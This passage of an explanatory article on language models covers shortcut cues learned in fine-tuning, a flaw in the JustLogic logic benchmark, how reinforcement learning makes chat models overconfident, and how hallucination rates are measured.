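A prompted GPT-4 differs from a fine-tuned BERT in at least three ways: it is much larger, it was trained to continue text rather than fill in blanks, and it was not fine-tuned on the data set in question. Any of these differences could explain its better results on HANS.

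In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) removed the third difference by fine-tuning BERT and three Llama models on the same altered data. In one experiment, they inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The word appeared in none of the one-star reviews, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. They then tested each model on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. Other cues included naming a country instead of a city, and rewriting texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

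The table shows F1 in percent, first on data with the familiar pattern and then on data with the reversed pattern. The last column shows the average drop over all 12 combinations of cue and data set in the paper.

| Fine-tuned model | "Honestly" in Yelp reviews | Author's style in texts about emotions | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63 → 31 | 64 → 19 | 33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51 → 47 | 57 → 26 | 11 |
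| Llama 2 13B | 72 → 16 | 50 → 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56 → 46 | 57 → 20 | 15 |

All the Llama models were affected, but on average less than BERT. Size alone does not explain the differences among the Llama models, since the largest had the largest single drop. Comparing Llama with BERT is also a poor test of the training objective, because Llama is dozens of times larger and was trained on much more text. The earlier comparisons of generative and discriminative classifiers matched the models' sizes, but their results conflicted.

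The evidence about fine-tuning is stronger. After fine-tuning on unaltered film reviews, the Llama 3.2 1B model in Singh's experiments scored 93.2%. After fine-tuning on reviews in which capital letters revealed 99% of the labels, a model with the same size and pretraining scored 49.0% on ordinary text, which is no better than guessing. Llama 2 13B's failures on HANS show that a model can also have shortcuts before fine-tuning, but a model that would otherwise have done well can learn one from a data set with a strong cue.

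Encoders can also classify texts without being fitted to a single data set. An encoder trained on NLI can take a new text as the premise and pair it with a hypothesis for each label, such as "this text is about sport". *BTZSC* (2026) tested encoders on eight English classification tasks without training them on any. ModernBERT-large had an average F1 of 0.20 before NLI training and 0.53 after. A smaller ModernBERT, trained to give similar texts similar vectors, reached 0.67. These scores are well below what fine-tuned encoders typically achieve. An encoder used this way can't learn cues from the new data set, but it may still use cues it learned from MNLI.

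### Word overlap in newer models

All the chat models in the 2024 studies are now obsolete. Yuan and colleagues had to ask their models to reason step by step. Developers now train models to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No one appears to have published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026, but a test of logical deduction is an indirect check.

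*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses computer-generated puzzles and now includes results for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026. In each puzzle, a model reads some premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. For example, the premises may be that relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that in either case fertilizers contain phosphorus. The statement that fertilizers contain phosphorus is then true. The puzzles combine sentences at random, so general knowledge is of little use.

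Chen and colleagues found a flaw in their own test. Statements whose correct answer is "true" or "false" always repeat or negate something in the premises, while "uncertain" statements come from elsewhere. A rule that answers "uncertain" when the statement is missing from the premises, and otherwise uses negation words to choose between "true" and "false", scores up to 79.6% without reasoning, which is better than seven of the ten models they tested.

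They therefore scored the models again on the questions that this rule gets wrong. The table also shows the models' scores on the questions whose answer is true or false, and how often each model answered "uncertain", the correct answer to 34.9% of all questions.

| | All questions | True or false only | Where the rule fails | Answered "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% | 43.0% |
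| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8% | 52.4% | 55.1% | 35.0% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% | – |

GPT-5.5's lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. A model that depended on the rule would score close to zero in the third column, so GPT-5.5 must be doing something else. (The human figures come from 18 people who answered seven questions each.)

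It is less clear that the weaker models were using word overlap. More than four in five of the questions that the rule gets wrong have "true" or "false" as their answer, and Llama 3 70B did equally badly on true-or-false questions in general. It answered "uncertain" to about a third of them. A model that relied on overlap would answer "true" or "false" instead, because the words of those statements appear in the premises. Llama 3 70B seems to have lost points mainly because it says "uncertain" too often, and the new scoring removes most of the questions where "uncertain" is correct. Llama 3 8B, which answered "uncertain" about as often as it should, lost only 2.7 points.

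Fitting also matters on this test. Chen and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the statements without their premises, and it scored 63.2%. It had learned that introductory phrases such as "the claim that" tend to be missing from uncertain statements but nearly always accompany the others. This repeats the hypothesis-only result from NLI in a data set generated by a program.

### What post-training does to confidence

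A language model's confidence can mean the percentage it outputs when prompted for one, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests, or the probability it assigns to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the second is the probability that the next token is the letter of that answer (A, B, C or D), so it can be compared directly with a classifier's confidence.

By this measure, models are often well calibrated before chat training and overconfident afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI figure showing GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities closely match how often the answers are right, but afterwards they no longer do.

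A simple case shows why this could happen. Suppose the evidence makes A the right answer with a probability of 60% and B with 40%, and a model chooses A with probability *q*. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, whose average here is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest at *q* = 0.6, so the best model is also a calibrated one. Reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer instead maximises

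0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

This is highest at *q* = 1, so the model gets the most reward by always choosing A, even though A is wrong 40% of the time. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the effect. With the formula that Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy and a training strength β of 10, the probability of A would rise from 60% to 92%.

The tests that developers compete on also reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence it should have before answering. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely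 to be right.

If the base model is still well calibrated, its probabilities can help correct the chat model's. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give both models the same questions. Without needing the right answers, they choose a temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities close to the base model's. For instance, if the base model gives answer A 70% and the chat model gives it 99%, the temperature has to rise.

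Luo and colleagues use only questions on which both models choose the same answer. When the models disagree, the base model's low probability for the chat model's answer is a poor guide to whether that answer is right, since chat training often improves accuracy. With four options, if the base model gives the chat model's choice less than 25%, the temperature that best matches the chat model's confidence to the base model's on that question is infinite, which makes all four options equally likely. Including many such questions would leave the chat model underconfident.

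On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the method reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 3 12B's chat version from 23.68 to 8.60 points. Temperature scaling, which unlike this method needs the right answers, reduced it to 9.75. On medical questions, using the base version of Gemma reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.23 to 6.99 points, even though the two models come from different companies.

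Fine-tuned encoders seem to behave similarly. He et al. reduced RoBERTa's overconfidence by keeping its probabilities close to their pretrained values, much as Luo et al. use a base model as their reference.

But the causes of overconfidence in fine-tuned encoders and chat models are at least partly different. Fine-tuning an encoder still minimises cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities, and the overconfidence comes from fitting a small training set almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even with unlimited data, because the reward does not depend on whether the probabilities are accurate. Chat models are also trained with cross-entropy on demonstrations of good answers, as encoders are on labels. The evidence differs too, because a base language model is calibrated on the same questions that the chat model will answer, while RoBERTa's skill at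 filling in blanks does not measure its confidence in a label such as "toxic".

### How often chat models guess

Chat models can decline to answer, and they differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

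When they do not know an answer, some leading models guess more often than not, while others nearly always decline.

The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it does not measure how often the model is wrong overall. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on the other five has a rate of 100%, while one that declines all 100 has a rate of zero.

Instructions can also change the rate a lot. In the earlier SimpleQA experiment with GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives about 25% when the prompt contained no scoring rule and 98% when it included a rule giving credit only for correct answers.

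A standard classifier never declines, so its rate is 100% however accurate it is. A confidence threshold lowers the rate by letting the classifier decline. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the classifier made 185 mistakes when it had to label everything. With a 90% threshold, it made 50 mistakes and passed 500 texts to a person, so its rate was 50/550, or about 9%.
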